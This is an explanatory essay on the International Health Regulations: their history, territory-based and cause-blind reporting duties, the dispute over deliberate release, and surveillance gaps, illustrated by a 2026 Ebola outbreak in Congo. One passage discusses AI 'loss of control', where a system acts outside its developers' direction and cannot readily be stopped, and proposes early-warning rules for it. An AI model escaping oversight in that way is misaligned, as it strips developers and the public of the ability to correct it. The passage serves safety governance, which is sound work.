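# The International Health Regulations and the governance of threats that spread without a state behind them

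## What the International Health Regulations are and why they exist

The International Health Regulations are the binding international rules on how states detect, report and respond to disease and other health risks that may cross borders. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, administers them. They bind 196 states, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page. The current text dates from 2005 and was amended in 2014, 2022 and 2024. The 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196 states. The others had either rejected the amendments or had an extra year before being bound by them.

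Under Article 2, the purpose of the Regulations is for states and WHO to prevent and control the international spread of disease without "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade". These aims are in tension. Governments that fear a foreign outbreak can close their borders, and a government that expects its neighbours to do so has a reason to keep quiet about an outbreak at home.

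### How one country's delay becomes another's outbreak

A pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other organism that causes disease and multiplies in the people it infects. Its reproduction number, written R, is the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. If R is above 1, each round of infections is larger than the last and the outbreak grows. If R is below 1, the outbreak shrinks and dies out. The speed of growth also depends on T, the average gap between one person's infection and the infections that person passes on. While R holds steady and most people have no immunity, the time in which the number of infected people doubles is roughly:

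doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln R

Suppose each person with a hypothetical disease infects two others on average (an R of 2), with five days between one infection and the next. Cases double every five days, so ten infected people become about 180 in three weeks. If R is 3 and the gap is still five days, cases double in just over three days, and ten people become about 1,000 in three weeks.

Nobody sees these numbers as they happen, because of the incubation period, the time between infection and first symptoms. Suppose this is also five days. The people who have fallen ill by today were infected at least five days ago, and the outbreak has doubled since then, so about half of the people infected so far still feel well. Some of them will fly and pass a temperature check on arrival.

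To stop the growth, health workers have to prevent a share of infections equal to 1 − 1/R, which is half when R is 2 and two-thirds when R is 3. That share is the same on the first day as on the twenty-first, but the work needed to reach it grows with the number of cases. A district team can perhaps find and isolate the contacts of ten people, but the contacts of 180 will overwhelm it.

If each infected person has a 1% chance of travelling abroad while infectious, the chance that at least one of ten infected people carries the disease out of the country is about 10%. With 180 infected people, it is about 84%. An imported case may infect nobody, but each one adds to the risk of an outbreak abroad, and the country that receives these cases had no say in the three-week delay.

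The numbers above are made up, but the pattern is familiar to people who study outbreaks. Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, point to ample evidence that recognizing new diseases late leads to deaths, lets the diseases reach other countries, and disrupts trade and travel. *Global Public Health Security*, a 2007 article, gives the remedy, which is to detect and contain a disease while it is still local. Only the state where the outbreak begins can do this cheaply, but much of the benefit goes to other states. If the state also loses tourists and exports by reporting, reporting is a bad deal for it, and this is the main reason for having a common rule.

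### From quarantine conferences to a general duty to report

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, each state ran its own quarantine. As trade and travel grew faster and heavier, governments met in 1851 for the first International Sanitary Conference. Fidler (2003), in *Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control*, treats this as the start of international governance of infectious disease. *An Awkward Fit*, a history of the politics of drug-resistant infection, counts 14 such conferences in all and lists conventions in 1892, 1903, 1912 and 1926. The choice of diseases reflected the concerns of the states that attended. According to Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, European states cared most about cholera, and later plague and yellow fever, which they saw as arriving from elsewhere, and ignored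 smallpox and tuberculosis, which they already had.

WHO inherited this approach. In 1951 its member states adopted the International Sanitary Regulations, which covered plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. In 1969 they dropped typhus and relapsing fever and renamed the rules the International Health Regulations. (The version in the United Nations treaty collection lists four diseases, though some histories say the 1969 text still covered six.) In 1981 they removed smallpox, which had been eradicated, leaving plague, cholera and yellow fever.

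Because the Regulations listed only three diseases, they did not cover new ones. Baker and Fidler note that WHO could use only the information that governments supplied, and that governments often withheld it for fear of the consequences. States also imposed trade and travel restrictions well beyond what the rules allowed. In 1995 WHO's members called for a revision, but for years little came of it. Meanwhile, WHO built an outbreak network that drew on unofficial sources as well as governments. Between July 1998 and August 2001 it verified 578 outbreaks in 132 countries, including meningitis and anthrax. Fidler pointed out in March 2003 that this work had no basis in the Regulations, and he thought the old legal approach "may be moribund".

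The 2002–2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease the existing regulations did not list, ended the delay in revising them. WHO's members adopted a complete rewrite on 23 May 2005, and it came into force on 15 June 2007. Baker and Fidler call it a radical departure. The new regulations required states to report any event that might become an international emergency, whatever the disease, and allowed WHO to act on information from non-governmental sources. They also required each state to build core capacities, the minimum abilities to detect, assess, report and respond to such events.

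Before the 2005 rewrite, Fidler thought states were unlikely to bind themselves to minimum standards of surveillance, and he predicted that they would let WHO give only non-binding advice in an emergency. States did agree to minimum standards, at least on paper, but WHO's emergency advice is still non-binding, as he predicted. Later amendments have kept this structure. Those of 2014 and 2022 were technical, and those of 2024, which added a higher level of alarm called a pandemic emergency among other changes, mostly build on the 2005 design.

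### Who does what, and in what order

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopts and amends the Regulations. An ordinary treaty binds only the states that ratify it, but under WHO's constitution the Assembly's regulations bind every member state that does not object by a deadline. States bound in this way, and non-members that choose to join, are called States Parties. Hardiman (2012), in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, names the Holy See and Liechtenstein as the two non-members that had joined at that time.

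Every State Party must designate a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour and that sends the state's notifications. WHO's head, the Director-General, alone decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (an international emergency). Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. A panel of outside experts, the Emergency Committee, advises the Director-General on the decision.

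An event that goes the whole way passes through seven steps.

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Clinics, laboratories and local health offices notice unusual illness and tell national officials. WHO also gathers reports from unofficial sources. | Local offices must report at once |
| Assessment | National officials apply the Annex 2 test: is the event serious, is it unusual, could it spread abroad, and could it lead to travel or trade restrictions? | 48 hours |
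| Notification | The National Focal Point tells WHO of any event that may be an international emergency (Article 6). | 24 hours after assessment |
| Verification | If WHO hears of an event from another source, it asks the state concerned, which must answer with what it knows (Articles 9 and 10). | 24 hours for a first reply |
| Declaration | The Director-General consults the state and the Emergency Committee, then decides (Article 12). | 48 hours to seek the state's agreement, after which the process goes on without it |
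| Recommendations | The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which do not bind states (Article 15). | Three months, renewable |
| National measures | Each state decides what to do at home and at its borders. It may go beyond WHO's advice on certain conditions (Article 43). | 48 hours to tell WHO of extra measures that interfere with travel or trade |

Most events end without a declaration. National officials may conclude that an outbreak poses no risk abroad, or WHO may hear of it and help contain it. The order of steps can also change, since WHO sometimes learns of an outbreak from unofficial reports before the government has sent a notification.

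The limits on assessment and notification give national officials up to 72 hours to tell WHO about an event after they learn of it. In the invented outbreak above, where R is 2, the number of infected people grows by about half in that time, which a competent response can handle. The greater danger is in the days or weeks before officials know, when a rural clinic is treating odd cases of fever and nobody has yet seen a pattern. A deadline cannot shorten that period, and Baker and Fidler expected local and intermediate health offices to matter more to the speed of reporting than national ones. The regulations therefore emphasize core capacities, because a state cannot report an event it has no means of detecting.

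### Threats from states and threats from agents

Much of international security law deals with dangers that come from governments' own plans. In an arms-control treaty, a state promises not to build or keep certain weapons, and inspectors, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compare its declarations with what they find. A state that cheats does so because it wants the weapons.

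A pathogen can spread and cause harm without anyone directing it, and the government on whose territory it appears usually neither wanted it nor knew about it. WHO therefore asks that government how many people are ill, where they are, and how the disease is passing between them. Article 1 defines disease "irrespective of origin or source", which, as Baker and Fidler observe, covers natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. Neither a government's report nor a question from WHO implies that the government is at fault.

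These two sorts of danger overlap somewhat. Someone can release a pathogen on purpose, and governments do conceal outbreaks, and in those cases motives matter a good deal. But a government that conceals an outbreak is usually protecting its trade or reputation, and would be glad to see the disease gone. Other states can therefore offer it help and restraint in return for early news. Such a bargain would make little sense with a state that is hiding a weapons programme and is determined to keep it.

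Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) worry about loss of control, a danger that would likewise have no government's intention behind it. The term describes a situation in which an AI system acts outside its developers' or operators' direction and they cannot readily stop or correct it, but there is no settled threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both people passively ceding control and a system actively undermining it. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the definitions in use, finds no consensus, and proposes a scale. The scale runs from "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, through "bounded" loss of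 control, which they can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

These writers look to the Regulations mainly because of timing. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that there are no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Laws that require reports of AI incidents mostly do so only after harm has occurred, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* for both the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. They call the Regulations the clearest precedent for an earlier alarm, because a single case of smallpox obliges a state to notify WHO. Gomez and colleagues think such an alarm is justified when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible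 harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. Their example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The developer may notice that someone has copied them but cannot see what the copy does afterwards.

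## Duties that follow territory and ignore the cause

States must report even a single case of smallpox, however the patient caught it. Because the disease has been eradicated, a new case would almost certainly come from a laboratory or an attack, and the same deadline would apply either way. The duty is source-agnostic, meaning that it depends on the event and the danger it poses, regardless of what caused it or who is to blame. Most of the reporting duties in the Regulations are source-agnostic because of a few definitions and short phrases spread over five articles.

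### How the articles leave out the cause

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the current text, in which Article 1 defines disease as any illness or medical condition, "irrespective of origin or source", that does or could do people significant harm. Poisoning and radiation sickness therefore count along with infections. An event is either a manifestation of disease or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", so an event can occur before anyone falls ill. A leaking chemical tank would seem to qualify, as would a failed seal in a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses.

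These definitions are very broad, but states do not have to report everything that falls under them. Fidler (2005), in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, describes the defined terms as concentric circles that narrow to the international emergency. States narrow the range of events by applying the Annex 2 test, and none of its four questions is about who is at fault.

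Article 2 requires states and WHO to respond to an event in ways that are "commensurate with and restricted to public health risks". Article 1 excludes law enforcement and security measures from the definition of a health measure. WHO can therefore ask how a disease is spreading and advise on how to stop it, but the Regulations give it no power to rule on whether a government has broken an arms treaty.

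The duty to notify, in Article 6, covers events "within its territory", meaning the territory of the state that reports. What counts is where the event happens, and the nationality of the people or companies involved is irrelevant. If a foreign company's laboratory infects its own staff, the host country must notify WHO, while the company's home state has no duty under Article 6. This makes it possible to know who must report before anyone knows who was responsible. (For an AI system running on servers in several countries, it is less clear whose territory would count.)

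If an "unexpected or unusual public health event" may be an international emergency, Article 7 requires the state to give WHO all the relevant public health information, again "irrespective of origin or source". This largely repeats Article 6, for reasons that go back to the negotiations.

Article 9 also requires a state to tell WHO about health risks outside its territory that could spread disease internationally. The state must do so within 24 hours of receiving evidence, "as far as practicable". The evidence must consist of exported or imported human cases, contaminated goods, or insects and other animals that carry the infection. A hospital that treats a sick traveller may therefore set off a report about the country the traveller came from. Satellite pictures of a crowded foreign hospital would probably not trigger this duty.

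### Chemicals and radiation

For a century and a half, the international rules on disease had covered only infections. According to Fidler, WHO first signalled in February 2001 that it wanted them to cover more. Its members were wary. WHO's *Summary report of regional consultations* (2004) records agreement that the new rules should cover events of biological or unknown origin, but chemical and radiological events needed more discussion because other international bodies already dealt with them.

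WHO answered that people exposed to a chemical or to radiation often develop symptoms before anyone knows the cause. If the rules covered only infections, a government would need a diagnosis before it knew whether it had to report, and it would lose time when the event was most puzzling. WHO also commissioned a legal review, which found few conflicts with other treaties. Fidler was its main author, so he is not an independent source on this point, but the argument about diagnosis does not depend on him.

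A government can notify WHO of an event without knowing its cause or which agency is responsible for it. Suppose several scrap-metal workers come to a clinic with burns and vomiting. Their government assesses the cluster and can notify WHO before it knows that radiation is the cause. If the notification involves the competence of the International Atomic Energy Agency, WHO must pass it on to the agency immediately. The 2024 amendments extend this duty to notifications that concern any other intergovernmental organization. Under Article 14, WHO then coordinates with the body that has the main responsibility, and may still give health advice.

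The kind of agent does matter for the highest level of alarm, because only a communicable disease can be a pandemic emergency. A toxic cloud that crossed five borders could be at most an international emergency, however many people it harmed.

### The dispute over deliberate release

The first full draft of the new rules, in January 2004, had a separate article on deliberate releases. During that year's consultations, some governments objected that a criminal investigation or national security might prevent them from sharing specimens. At the November negotiations, the United States wanted to keep such an article. Brazil wanted it removed, as did Iran, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean members.

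The chair's draft of January 2005, in WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005), still had the article, in square brackets to show that it needed more discussion. The article would have required a state with evidence of an "intentional release of a biological, chemical or radionuclear agent" on its territory to give WHO information, materials and samples, as far as the state's security and law enforcement requirements allowed.

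There were two main arguments against the article. The first concerned WHO's neutrality. In December 2004 a United Nations panel had proposed that the Director-General keep the Security Council informed about suspicious outbreaks. Fidler quotes Graham Pearson, a specialist in biological weapons, who replied that this was "treading on dangerous ground" because governments let WHO in on the understanding that it comes to help. The second argument was that the article was unnecessary. Ten South American countries pointed out that the general duty to notify would already cover any deliberate release that posed an international health risk.

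The negotiators settled the matter in May 2005 by removing every mention of deliberate release. The draft definition of disease had listed biological, chemical and radionuclear sources, and the final one has "irrespective of origin or source" in place of the list. The bracketed article became Article 7. Each side gave something up, as a comparison of the two versions shows:

| | Draft article, January 2005 | Article 7 as adopted |
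|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Evidence of an intentional release | Evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may be an international emergency |
| What the state must provide | Health information, materials and samples | Health information |
| Exception for security and law enforcement | Yes | No |

The change of trigger was probably the most useful part of the bargain, because under Article 7 a government has to report only that an unusual event is happening. Reporting under the draft article would have meant announcing an attack, perhaps on weak evidence and with a neighbour under suspicion.

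Fidler finds Article 7 awkward because it is unclear what it adds to Article 6, but he concludes that the Regulations apply to deliberate releases. The United States took the same view in January 2007, when it accepted the Regulations with one reservation and three "understandings", or statements of how it reads the text (reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Health Regulations (2005)*). Under the first, states must notify potential emergencies whether the release was natural, accidental or deliberate. Iran objected in June 2007 that most of the negotiating states had "categorically rejected" putting this interpretation into the text.

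Iran was right that the words had been proposed and then dropped, but that did not necessarily remove the duty. The South American states wanted to delete the article because they thought the general duty already covered deliberate releases, and a person infected in an attack plainly has an illness, whatever its origin. The American reading has also become fairly common. PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, a page from WHO's regional office for the Americas, describes the scope in nearly the same words.

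Iran had a stronger case against the second understanding, which concerns the duty to report risks seen abroad. Under it, the United States would not regard a notification as practicable if it undermined the ability of its armed forces to operate. The phrase "as far as practicable" was not in the January 2005 draft of this provision and was added in the final text. The draft also had an article requiring military personnel and equipment to comply with the Regulations, but the final text has no article on armed forces. Iran protested that most states had refused to exempt American forces and that the United States was now exempting them anyway. The understanding leaves a gap, because a large military with bases and doctors around the world may well be the first to notice an outbreak abroad.

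The reservation itself was about federalism. Where core capacities fall within the powers of the 50 state governments, the United States promised only to recommend that they meet the obligations. Iran called this a way for those governments to opt out. Iran did not object to the third understanding, that the Regulations create no rights that private parties can enforce in court. The database lists no objection from any other country to the American note.

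In July 2025 the United States rejected the 2024 amendments (US Department of Health and Human Services, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations*, 2025). Those amendments changed neither the definition of disease nor Article 7, so the rejection did not reopen the question of deliberate release.

### One outbreak with three possible causes

Suppose a provincial hospital admits twelve people with severe pneumonia over ten days. Three die, tests for the usual causes come back negative, and two nurses fall ill. A farmer may have caught a new virus from his pigs, a technician at a university laboratory may have infected herself and taken the bus home, or someone may have released the virus on purpose in a railway station. The doctors see the same twelve patients in each case, and they may not learn how the outbreak began for weeks, if ever.

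A government has the same duties under the Regulations whatever caused the outbreak. It must assess the event using the Annex 2 test and, after notifying WHO, keep sending case numbers and laboratory results. A government that delays notification for a week breaks the same rule whether the virus came from a pig or was released by a terrorist. WHO must also offer to help assess the risk regardless of the cause, and Article 12 does not list fault among the factors the Director-General must consider before declaring an international emergency.

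The duties may still begin at different times, depending on the cause. If the disease comes from pigs, there is probably nothing to notice until people fall ill. A laboratory accident may count as an event in its own right, so if a technician reports a torn glove the same afternoon, officials could have something to assess before anyone falls ill. The same is true if police find an empty flask in a station.

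Other bodies of law do depend on the cause. The main one is the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or transfer biological weapons. NTI, an American organization that works on weapons of mass destruction, notes that the Convention's title and first article do not explicitly ban using them. But CBW Events, which reports on the Convention's meetings, explains that any use must still follow from a violation, because nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it. Another is the general law of state responsibility, under which a state owes reparation for harm if the conduct that caused it counts as the state's own and broke one of its international obligations.

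| | Animal spillover | Laboratory accident | Deliberate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess, notify and answer WHO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breach of the Biological Weapons Convention | No | Not if the work was peaceful | Yes if a state did it. If a private group did, the question is whether the state had taken the measures required to prohibit such weapons at home |
| Reparation for the outbreak itself | Unlikely | Possible if the state ran the laboratory or failed in a duty to supervise it, though lawyers would dispute what that duty was | Yes if the state's own agents did it |

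The cause can also determine who may get help. Under Article VII of the Convention, states promise to assist a country only once the Security Council has decided that a violation has put it in danger. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) describes a growing emphasis on the humanitarian side of this promise, and worry about how the world would respond to a deliberate outbreak. Fidler's remark that the weapons treaties "paid no attention" to what should follow an attack is therefore too strong. WHO can send experts without a Security Council decision, as soon as the government asks for them or accepts its offer. CBW Events describes considerable overlap between the responses that natural and deliberate outbreaks require, particularly when there are mass casualties.

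This design works well in the first days, when nobody knows the cause and a government can report an event without admitting anything. The 2024 amendments help a little more. They changed "may" to "should" in the Article 8 provision on keeping WHO advised when a government has too little information to complete the Annex 2 test.

The protection weakens as a state learns more about the event. Once it has notified WHO, Article 6 requires it to pass on the details available to it, including, where possible, the "source and type of the risk". A government that has learned about the technician is therefore supposed to tell WHO. Its first report need not admit responsibility, but full follow-up reports may amount to a confession, which gives governments an obvious reason to stop sending them. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 was partly about information of this kind.

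### What the design leaves out

Because the duties begin with an event, they do little to prevent it. Phelan and Gostin describe a "containment bias" in the 2005 rules, which aim to keep disease from crossing borders but neglect how people first catch it, such as through contact with infected animals. The 2024 amendments added the word "prevent" to the core capacities that states must build. But the Regulations still set no safety standards for university laboratories and no rules for how farmers keep pigs.

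The Regulations have no scheme of liability. A country cannot use them to claim losses from a neighbour whose outbreak spread across the border. When several governments raised compensation in the 2004 consultations, they meant compensation for states that had reported openly and suffered for it, or that had faced excessive restrictions. Early reporting probably depends partly on this omission, because health ministries would have to clear notifications with their lawyers if these could be used as evidence in a damages claim. But without liability, the Regulations give a careless state no financial reason to take more care.

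The Regulations bind only states and WHO, which leaves a further gap for private bodies. The university has a duty to report its accident only if national law imposes one. If it hides the accident and the government never hears of it, the university has broken no international rule. The government may not have broken its duty to notify either, because the 24 hours start only once it has assessed the information, which it never received. At most, its surveillance was too weak. The same problem would arise with a drug company that spotted an odd cluster among its trial patients. How well such a rule works for dangers that begin inside private organizations therefore depends on national law.

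The territorial rule assumes that a government controls its territory, which is often untrue in eastern Congo. The rebel group M23 seized Goma, the region's largest city, in January 2025. The health ministry in Kinshasa still has to assess and notify events there, because the territory is still Congo's, but its officials may be unable to reach the clinics. The rebels can reach them but have no duties under the Regulations. The 2024 amendments require states to build the capacity to respond "in fragile and humanitarian settings", but this does little to solve the problem, because the duty still falls on a government that may not control the area.

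Governments partly anticipated this problem in the 2004 consultations. Many wanted WHO teams to enter a country only with its consent, and some thought WHO could act according to accepted international practice where there was no national authority at all. The final text relies on consent and has no rule for places without an authority. Such a rule would not have covered eastern Congo anyway. The recognized government in Kinshasa can give consent, but its permission does not get a WHO team past a rebel checkpoint.

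Taiwan's authorities run a working health system on territory they control, but Taiwan is not a State Party to the Regulations, and China claims sovereignty over it. WHO assisted Taiwan during the 2003 SARS outbreak, which strengthened the Taiwanese case for direct contact. In November 2004 Nicaragua proposed amendments that would have applied the new rules to Taiwan, but the chair's draft did not include them.

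The negotiators adopted Article 3, which sets a goal of "universal application for the protection of all people of the world". By Fidler's account, Taiwan took this as grounds for dealing with WHO directly, while China held that it changed nothing. In May 2005 China and WHO signed a memorandum requiring WHO to seek China's consent before contacting Taiwan. Taiwan had no part in negotiating the memorandum and refused to recognize it. China sees no gap in coverage, because the Regulations apply to all of China and it considers Taiwan part of China. That would make Beijing responsible for reporting an outbreak in Taipei, even though it does not run the hospitals there.

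## Detecting outbreaks and checking unofficial reports

Article 5 requires each state to build core capacities for detecting outbreaks, and Annex 1 lists them for local, provincial and national health services. Most states had until June 2012, five years after the Regulations came into force, to build them. States that obtained both permitted extensions had until 2016.

### From the clinic to the capital

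Detection begins with the people who treat the sick or bury the dead. Under Annex 1, in the text WHO circulated in 2024, local health workers must be able to notice "disease or death above expected levels for the particular time and place". To do that, they need to know what is normal. The early symptoms of Ebola include fever and headache, which a nurse in a town with a lot of malaria sees every day. She may not suspect Ebola until a colleague or several patients die.

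The nurse reports to a district or provincial health office, which Annex 1 calls the intermediate level. Officials there must confirm the report, assess it immediately and pass it to the national level if it is urgent. Since the 2024 amendments, they must also be able to help local staff investigate and send samples to a laboratory.

Laboratory confirmation is often the hardest step. Someone has to take blood safely from a patient who may have a deadly infection, then transport it over bad roads to a laboratory with electricity and trained staff. The laboratory also needs a test that detects the pathogen, because a negative result rules out only the virus tested for.

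The 48-hour limit for assessing an urgent report starts only when the report reaches national officials. They can use a foreign laboratory if their own cannot do the analysis.

A weakness at any step can hold up everything after it. If the clinic, the provincial office, the laboratory and the national office each acted promptly nine times in ten, independently of one another, about a third of outbreaks would still face a delay at one or more steps.

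### What the preparedness scores measure

Article 54 requires states to report on their core capacities every year, as WHO's *IHR States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Reporting* explains. Officials rate their own country on 15 capacities, such as surveillance and laboratories, to produce a score out of 100. For 2024, WHO gives an average of 64 worldwide and 50 in its African region. Nearly every state reports. WHO's *Health Emergency Preparedness* (2026) gives a total of 195 submissions for 2025, although Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, cites another WHO report that gives 191.

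Officials grade their own work, which is a problem because a high score looks good at home and a low one may help attract foreign money. In WHO's Western Pacific region, the average score rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022, then fell to 66% in 2023, according to *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2025). Scores in nine states changed by at least ten percentage points. Some of the change may be real, since many governments hired staff for COVID-19 and later let them go, but laboratories and reporting systems do not usually change that fast.

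States can also invite outside experts to score them, in what WHO calls a Joint External Evaluation. These evaluations are more credible, but they are voluntary and accumulate slowly. WHO supported 20 in 2025.

COVID-19 let researchers test whether countries with high preparedness scores had better outcomes. Much of their work used the Global Health Security Index, which NTI and researchers at Johns Hopkins University compile mainly from public documents. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both went on to have very high death tolls. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It estimated infection rates and the share of infected people who died, adjusted for factors such as the age of the population, and found no meaningful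 association between either outcome and preparedness indices. Countries where people trusted the government and one another tended to have fewer infections.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a different result in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*. They used excess deaths, or deaths above the number expected in a normal year, because a country with poor testing can appear to have had a mild epidemic. After they adjusted for age, countries with higher Index scores tended to have lower excess mortality. Some of these researchers had worked on the Index and had a stake in the result, but their objection to raw death counts is sound. Both studies depend on modelled estimates because many countries count neither infections nor deaths well.

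Neither study shows much about detection, because deaths over many months depend on lockdowns, vaccines, hospitals and public trust. A country could find its first case on the first day and still have many deaths.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo shows that an overall score can be a poor guide to the next outbreak. GHS Index's *Congo (Democratic Republic)* (2021) gives it 26.1 out of 100, ranking it 167th of 195 countries, with zero for infection control in health facilities. Yet Congo has more experience of Ebola than any other country. It declared an outbreak in Kasaï province on 4 September 2025 and declared it over on 1 December, after 64 cases. Five months later an outbreak of a different virus spread for weeks in Ituri province, in the northeast, before anyone identified it, although the country's score had not collapsed in between.

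### Reports from outside governments

Article 9 lets WHO use unofficial reports from newspapers, scientists, aid groups and social media, so it does not have to wait for official ones. It may keep a source's identity confidential only where this is "duly justified", which matters to a doctor reporting against her government's wishes.

Before acting on such a report, WHO must try to verify it with the state concerned, which has 24 hours to reply under Article 10. If the state turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states. The 2024 amendments changed the word from "may" to "should".

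Article 11 gives governments another reason to notify WHO. WHO generally cannot share the contents of an official notification with other states until certain conditions are met, such as an international emergency or confirmed spread abroad. That restriction does not cover unofficial reports that WHO receives under Article 9, so a government that does not notify WHO has less control over what other states learn.

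ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, began in 1994 as an email list and is one of the oldest of these unofficial channels. Doctors, vets and others send in reports or news articles, and specialist moderators check them, add comments and publish them for anyone to read. It runs on little money, and in 2023 many of its moderators stopped work in a dispute over pay and a plan to charge subscribers.

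WHO's own main tool is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, which it developed with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Software collects online articles and posts in many languages, removes duplicates and sorts what is left by disease and place. Analysts then decide what deserves attention. They discard nearly everything, as the figures for 15–21 June 2026 in WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) show:

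| Stage of WHO's screening | Number in the week |
|---|---|
| Raw signals scanned | About 666,000 |
| Signals that analysts categorized | 36 |
| Signals they escalated | 23 |
| New events WHO verified | 4 |

The signals that week included a missing radioactive source in the Americas, contaminated infant formula and a mass death of seals. The volume is smaller at regional level, but there too only a small share of the information leads to an identified risk or event. WHO/Europe's *2025* reports that its staff analysed over 110,000 pieces of information in the second half of that year and identified 35 new risks and 56 new events.

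WHO has long said that more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. The figure is old, and it depends on what counts as a first report, because a local newspaper may get its story from a health official who has already told the national government. Still, it suggests that WHO would learn of many outbreaks late if it relied on official notifications alone.

In 2025 WHO assessed 472 events and substantiated 396 of them (84%), according to Ramakrishnan's account of WHO's report to its members. WHO sent states 255 requests for verification, and they answered 61% within the 24-hour deadline. Ramakrishnan objects that WHO does not explain what happened to the other 100 or so. States may have answered some on the second day and others not at all, and the difference matters for judging whether Article 10 works.

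### A target of seven days, one day and seven days

Capacity scores describe what a health system has, but the 2021 paper *7-1-7*, by Frieden and colleagues, proposed measuring how fast the system works. Under the proposal, health services should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible public health authority within one day, and complete early response actions within another seven. Those actions include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and treating patients safely.

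*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response to public health threats in five countries* (Bochner et al., 2023) applies the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

| Target | Events that met it |
|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 22 of 41 (54%) |
| Notification within 1 day | 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Early response within 7 days | 20 of 41 (49%) |
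| All three | 11 of 41 (27%) |

These countries did best at notification, the step for which the Regulations set the strictest deadlines. The results probably overstate their performance, because the sample cannot include outbreaks that nobody noticed. The starting dates are also uncertain, since investigators work them out afterwards and may find an earlier case if they look harder. In 2025, WHO assessed whether 17 African countries could carry out similar reviews of their recent outbreaks.

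The target is attractive mainly because officials can trace a missed deadline to a particular step. If a record shows that samples waited nine days for a vehicle, a health minister knows what to fix, which she could not easily learn from a laboratory score of 50.

### How the virus in Ituri went unidentified

Several related viruses cause Ebola disease. Ebola virus, formerly called Zaire Ebola virus, has been the most common in past outbreaks. Bundibugyo virus is rarer. Its only known outbreaks were in Uganda in 2007 and Congo in 2012, and about 30–50% of patients died in them. It has no licensed vaccine or specific treatment.

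Congolese health officials began to worry about possible Ebola deaths in the northeast in mid-April 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Ebola testing has improved in DRC but still isn't nearly enough* (2026). Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who heads the national biomedical research institute, told its reporters that the laboratory in Bunia, Ituri's capital, tested the first samples on 30 April. The results were negative. On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, a busy mining area where four health workers had died within four days. LabMedica's *Diagnostic gaps complicate Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak response in Congo* puts total deaths at about 50 by then.

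A rapid response team investigated in depth on 13 May. The Bunia laboratory tested 20 samples from nearby Rwampara, and these were negative too. Officials sent samples to Muyembe's institute in Kinshasa, more than 1,000 kilometres away, where eight of the first 13 tested positive. WHO (2026) gives both 14 and 15 May as the date of confirmation, and the government declared the outbreak on 15 May. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths, and WHO declared an international emergency almost at once.

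Cullinan (2026) reported in *WHO Declares DRC Ebola Outbreak a Public Health Emergency* that the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, blamed uncontrolled spread on a "four-week detection delay". WHO also writes of a four-week gap, but the dates it gives, 25 April and 14 May, are only 19 days apart. The gap is about four weeks if counted from mid-April, when officials first became worried.

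The virus had probably been spreading for longer than that. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, cite a genetic analysis that points to at least a month and a half of transmission. The known dates allow a rough division of the delay:

| Step | Approximate dates in 2026 | Time | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing unusual illness | Early April or before, to mid-April | Unknown, perhaps weeks | Symptoms resembled malaria and influenza |
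| Taking and testing the first samples | Mid-April to 30 April | About two weeks | Unclear; fighting and poor roads slow sample transport |
| Looking beyond the negative result | 30 April to 13 May | About two weeks | The test in Bunia could not detect this virus |
| Confirming the virus in Kinshasa | 13 May to 14 or 15 May | One or two days | Distance |
| Declaring the outbreak | 15 May | Same day | None |

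(Bhadelia and colleagues date the initial samples to 5 May. They may mean a later batch, but if they are right, the second step took longer and the third was shorter.)

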